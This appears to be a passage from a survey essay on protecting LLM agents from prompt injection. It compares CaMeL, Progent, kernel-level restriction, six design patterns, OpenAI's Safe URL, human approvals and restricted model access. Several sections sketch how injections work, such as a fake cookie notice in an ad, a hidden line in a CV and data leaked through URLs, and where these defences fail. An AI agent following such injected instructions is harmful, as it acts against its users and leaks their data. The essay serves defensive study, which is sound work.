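CaMeL's drawbacks looked small on AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues report that it lowered the score by seven points, used nearly three times as many tokens and let no injection succeed within its threat model. But Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. In one of the others, the agent pays a bill by reading a file and sending the money. All 60 of their own tasks require a change of plan, for instance when a shop emails a login code halfway through a purchase. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison, so it means little that no attack succeeded either.

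Li's team chose only tasks that need replanning, so 0% is a worst case. An operator needs to know how many of its own tasks are like this. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data is. "Do everything on my to-do list" isn't data-independent, because the list determines which tools the agent needs. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that software engineering is also a poor fit for fixed plans, because a programmer's agent has to read feedback and revise its approach many times.

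A planner can prepare for surprises by writing more branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planner specify mouse clicks and typing without seeing the screen. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches on AgentDojo. The 57% in the table allows five attempts per task, so the 28% for a single attempt better represents what a user would get. The extra branches also give attackers more to exploit. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's site, because the plan already included a step for closing cookie notices.

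CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models, but these models also need it less against familiar attacks. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected Fable 5 and none of 949 against GPT-5.5. These results alone would not justify a 13-point drop in task completion. However, the attacks were static, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not withstand adaptive ones. The case for CaMeL is strongest where a single successful attack would do serious damage, such as in payments.

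### Looser restrictions

Progent lets the agent plan as it goes, but checks each tool call against rules about which tools and inputs it may use. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed to deceive the model that writes Progent's rules succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is one of the few adaptive tests of such a system, but it is a weak one because the team used a single attack template, and they think the template's milder wording may have made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions.

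*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves the restriction into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The prompt still listed every function, but the kernel let the agent call only permitted ones. Attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded 6–7% of the time, down from 46–49%. The attacks that still succeeded probably used functions that the user's task also needed.

In *INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, neither Progent nor a simplified CaMeL-style rule clearly reduced attacks on agents that run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). *INFUSE* did not test the full CaMeL. Still, restrictions work better on narrow tools than on a shell. A shell can do almost anything on a computer, so it is hard to write a rule that allows useful commands and stops harmful ones.

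### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models. They recommend building more limited agents, designed so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
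|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | At most trigger a listed action, if the injection is in the user's message |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
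| Dual LLM | A privileged model uses a quarantined model's results without seeing them | Change the text that the quarantined model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading any data, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software turns the user's message into a query, then deletes the message from the prompt | Affect the query, but not how the model words the reply |

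Map-reduce suits the recruiter's software from the NCSC essay. A separate model reads each CV and returns only a score from 0 to 100, and ordinary code ranks the applicants. A hidden line in one CV can't change the other applicants' scores or make the model send an email. It can still raise its own applicant's score enough to win an interview, which was the applicant's only aim in the essay's example.

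Restricting answers to scores, dates or fixed choices also makes plans more flexible. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), the privileged model may read such answers and use them to choose its next step, because a number cannot contain an instruction. Red Hat notes that developers have to build this separately for each application, and that agents sometimes perform worse because the short answers leave out context.

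Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, since a stranger's message should rarely determine what the assistant does. This is true when the task is to notify colleagues about a holiday, but not when the request is "deal with my unread messages", because the messages then determine the work.

### Safe URL

OpenAI uses Safe URL in ChatGPT and Atlas to guard one action, opening web addresses, because an address can carry stolen data to the site's owner. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a crawler with no access to users' conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web. If the crawler has recorded the exact address, the agent opens it automatically. Otherwise the software stops the agent or warns the user. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites wouldn't be enough,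 because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would stop reading them.

Some warnings concern legitimate links. In an example from OpenAI's help pages, a link to a car search reveals that the user lives in London. ChatGPT also asks users to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

Like CaMeL's policy check, Safe URL can work without detecting the injection. But the agent's plan isn't fixed, and Safe URL applies only to silent leaks through the URL itself. An injection on an approved page can still mislead the agent about what the page contains.

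### Approvals and policies

Many of these designs ask the user when the software can't decide. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and Willison mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Checking a draft email is easy on a desktop computer but much harder through a voice assistant. Even a careful reader won't notice data hidden in invisible characters.

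The rarity of attacks makes this worse. If an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 5,000 comes from an attack, the user will see an attack about once every 250 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests. Designers should therefore require approval only for a few serious actions.

These designs also depend on people writing the policies correctly, which is hard. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission system confusing, and Amazon itself made AgentCore's default role too broad. Labels can also be wrong from the start. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the software will treat it as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

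Policies can also be too strict. On long tasks with many tools, Li and colleagues found that Progent's mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. Users complain about a strict policy right away, while a loose one causes no trouble until someone attacks, so policies will probably tend to loosen over time.

### Restricted access when the answer is the harm

All these designs control the model's actions. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes from its scope attacks that only produce text, such as a misleading summary. The designs do even less against jailbreaks. Under the privilege rule, for example, the user's own text doesn't lower the model's privileges.

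Developers can reduce harm from any jailbreak technique by limiting who uses their most capable models. Suppose a model has ten million users and one in 100,000, or 100 people, would use a jailbreak to do serious harm. If only 1,000 people have access, the expected number falls to 0.01, even if the company chooses them at random and the jailbreak stays just as easy. Careful vetting should lower it further.

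Some restrictions of this kind already exist. Mythos 5 returned first to selected US organisations, and OpenAI reserves Astra's looser settings for vetted researchers. Fable 5 applies the same idea to individual requests by passing blocked ones to a weaker model, which limits the harm to what that model can do.

Restricting a model to vetted customers shuts out some legitimate users, such as security researchers with no employer to vouch for them. Vetting also fails if a criminal steals an approved customer's credentials, which are worth more when few people have them. The restriction protects the public only until another developer offers a similar model to everyone or publishes its weights.
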